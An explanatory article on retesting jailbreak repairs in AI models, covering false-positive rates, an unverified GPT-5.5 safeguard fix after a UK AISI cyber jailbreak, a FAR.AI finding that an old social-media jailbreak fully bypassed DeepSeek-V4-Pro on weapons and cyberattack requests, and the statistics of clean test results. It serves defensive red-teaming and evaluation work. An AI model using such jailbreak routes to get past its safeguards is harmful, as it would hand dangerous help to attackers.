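Developers can measure progress against attackers by how much effort a new jailbreak takes. For certain kinds of malicious request, the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. This doesn't show how much any one repair contributed, because the models may have differed in other ways. To find that out, the same team would have to attack the same model with and without the repair.

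### Harmless requests that the repair blocks

A developer can stop almost any attack by blocking enough requests, so the retest should also check whether the repair blocks harmless ones. It should include harmless requests that resemble the attack and a random sample of ordinary requests. For a repair meant to stop cyber misuse, the similar requests might be routine debugging, which Anthropic's new Fable 5 classifier sometimes blocks by mistake. Testers are more likely to find mistaken blocks among the similar requests, but they need the random sample to estimate how often users will encounter them.

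Small increases in the false positive rate matter in a popular product. If a repair raises the rate from 0.1% to 0.2% and people send ten million harmless requests a day, the product will block another 10,000 of them. A test of 1,000 harmless requests would produce about one false positive before the repair and two after it, a difference the developer couldn't distinguish from chance.

The developer would need about 23,500 requests per version to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase if it tested the old and new versions on separate samples. It can usually use fewer by sending the same requests to both versions and examining those where the result changed. Staff can then read the newly blocked requests and decide whether they were harmless.

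### The unverified GPT-5.5 repair

The system that testers attack may differ from the one customers get, as happened with GPT-5.5. After UK AISI developed a universal cyber jailbreak in six hours, OpenAI responded by updating its safeguards several times. UK AISI was going to check the final configuration, but OpenAI's system card says a configuration issue "in the version provided" prevented this.

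The Decoder places the issue in the deployed version, but OpenAI's card, the more direct source, describes a fault in the version sent to UK AISI. That fault might have affected only the test, while one in the deployed version could have left customers with weaker safeguards.

The card also says that the final launch configuration blocked all the verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks from OpenAI's external red-teaming campaigns. It describes these campaigns separately from UK AISI's work, so the claim may not cover UK AISI's jailbreak. Even if it does, this would be OpenAI's own check of the repair, not the independent one UK AISI had planned.

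None of this means the repair failed. It means that OpenAI released the model without independent confirmation that the repair worked.

Developers can make such a mix-up less likely by giving testers a list of everything that affects the result, including the model, system prompt, classifiers, blocking thresholds, connected tools and account settings. Both sides can also start by sending a prompt that the classifier should always block, as a quick check.

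After release, someone should run a small part of the retest through an ordinary customer account. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI gave its private testers a special connection that mirrored the product's behaviour. Such a connection is useful for testing, but it can behave differently from the product, especially if the developer updates one and forgets the other.

### An old jailbreak in DeepSeek-V4-Pro

A flaw can also return or remain when the developer releases a new model. FAR.AI found an extreme example in DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) tested the model with requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism.

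The successor to DeepSeek-V3.2 blocked every request that red-teamers made directly. They then tried a jailbreak posted on social media for V3.2, which worked on all the requests without any changes and took about 15 minutes of effort. Two other attacks, which took 45 and 150 minutes, each worked on 99.6% of requests. The jailbroken model kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding.

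A test using only direct requests would have given the model a perfect score. Struppek and colleagues conclude that any updates to the model's internal safeguards had failed to address the known jailbreak. It is unclear whether DeepSeek overlooked the jailbreak or tried and failed to fix it. Either way, a developer with a collection of public jailbreaks could have found the problem before release in less than an hour.

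DeepSeek can still add a classifier to its own hosted service, which FAR.AI used for the tests, but it can't repair copies of the model that people have already downloaded. If it publishes a better version, anyone who wants to use the jailbreak can keep the old one. For an open-weight model, the developer therefore has to finish the retest before release.

Each saved attack should include the exact prompts, settings, scoring rules and original success rate, so that someone else can run it without the original tester's help. The developer should restrict access to the collection because it could help an attacker. The developer should also rerun the attacks after changing a classifier or connecting a new tool, because an earlier repair may have depended on conditions that no longer hold.

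Passing these tests becomes weaker evidence as the collection ages, because developers may train new models on the saved attacks and attackers will have moved on to other methods. A failure is still informative, since it shows that the new system has a weakness the developer already knew about. OpenAI also plans to keep running automated attacks while GPT-5.6 is in use. These attacks may find weaknesses the old collection doesn't cover.

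### How much a clean result proves

Suppose a developer runs 299 independent attacks on a repaired system and none succeeds. If the true success rate were 1%, the chance of this result would be

(1 − 0.01)^299 ≈ 0.0495.

This is just under 5%, so the developer can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. But it doesn't follow that an attacker will probably fail. If the true rate were exactly 1%, the chance of at least one success in 69 independent attempts would be

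1 − (1 − 0.01)^69 ≈ 0.50.

Someone could make 69 attempts in an afternoon. More testing lowers the upper limit on the attack's success rate, but for any small rate, an attacker needs only about 23% as many attempts for an even chance of success as the developer needs to support its claim with 95% confidence. For example, the developer needs 2,995 trials with no successful attack to support a rate below 0.1%, while an attacker facing a rate of exactly 0.1% has an even chance of succeeding within 693 attempts.

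A single successful attack during the test makes it much harder to show that the attack's success rate is below 1%. A developer that decided beforehand to tolerate one success would need 473 trials to show this with 95% confidence. It shouldn't treat the success as a fluke and start again, because repeating the test until no attack succeeds would make the stated confidence meaningless.

The calculation also assumes that every trial gives new information. Suppose the tester got 299 trials by running 13 prompts 23 times each. If each prompt either always works or never does, the repeats add no information, and the tester has only 13 independent trials. Zero successes in 13 trials supports a rate below about 21%, rather than below 1%.

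Most real cases fall somewhere between these extremes. Statisticians often approximate the effective number of trials as

n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where n is the total number of trials, m is the number of runs per prompt and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same prompt. With 299 trials, 23 runs per prompt and a correlation of 0.1, the effective number is about 93. The clean result then supports a rate below roughly 3%. If testers can't estimate the correlation, they should use more prompts and fewer repeats.

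Correlation changes the attacker's chances too. If one prompt in 100 always works and the rest never do, an attacker who picks one at random and repeats it 69 times still has only a 1% chance of success, while one who tries 69 different prompts has a much better chance. An attacker who finds the working prompt can use it every time and share it, so an average success rate of 1% would badly understate the danger.

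New variants are a more serious problem, because the 1% limit applies only to attacks like those in the test, and running more trials wouldn't change that. The 299 clean results don't rule out a new method that works half the time. The adaptive team in the retest looks for such methods, but its failure to find one is harder to express as a percentage. It is better to report how long the team searched, what it knew and how many people took part. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* similarly expresses resistance as the cost of finding a jailbreak.

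Account bans can make an attack harder than the success rate suggests. Suppose each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success and the developer closes an account after ten failures. An attacker then has about a 10% chance with each account and needs seven accounts for an even chance overall. This is a small obstacle if opening an account takes only an email address, but it may stop most people if it takes a verified identity. The developer should therefore report separately how quickly it closes accounts and how often the same people return.

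Some repairs don't depend on these probabilities. After the housing association changes its assistant's permissions, a tester can log in as an ordinary tenant, bypass the model and request a neighbour's ticket from the ticket system. If the system checks permissions correctly, it will refuse the request, however persuasive a prompt to the model might be. The tester still has to check every route to the tickets, but doesn't have to guess every prompt that could fool the model.
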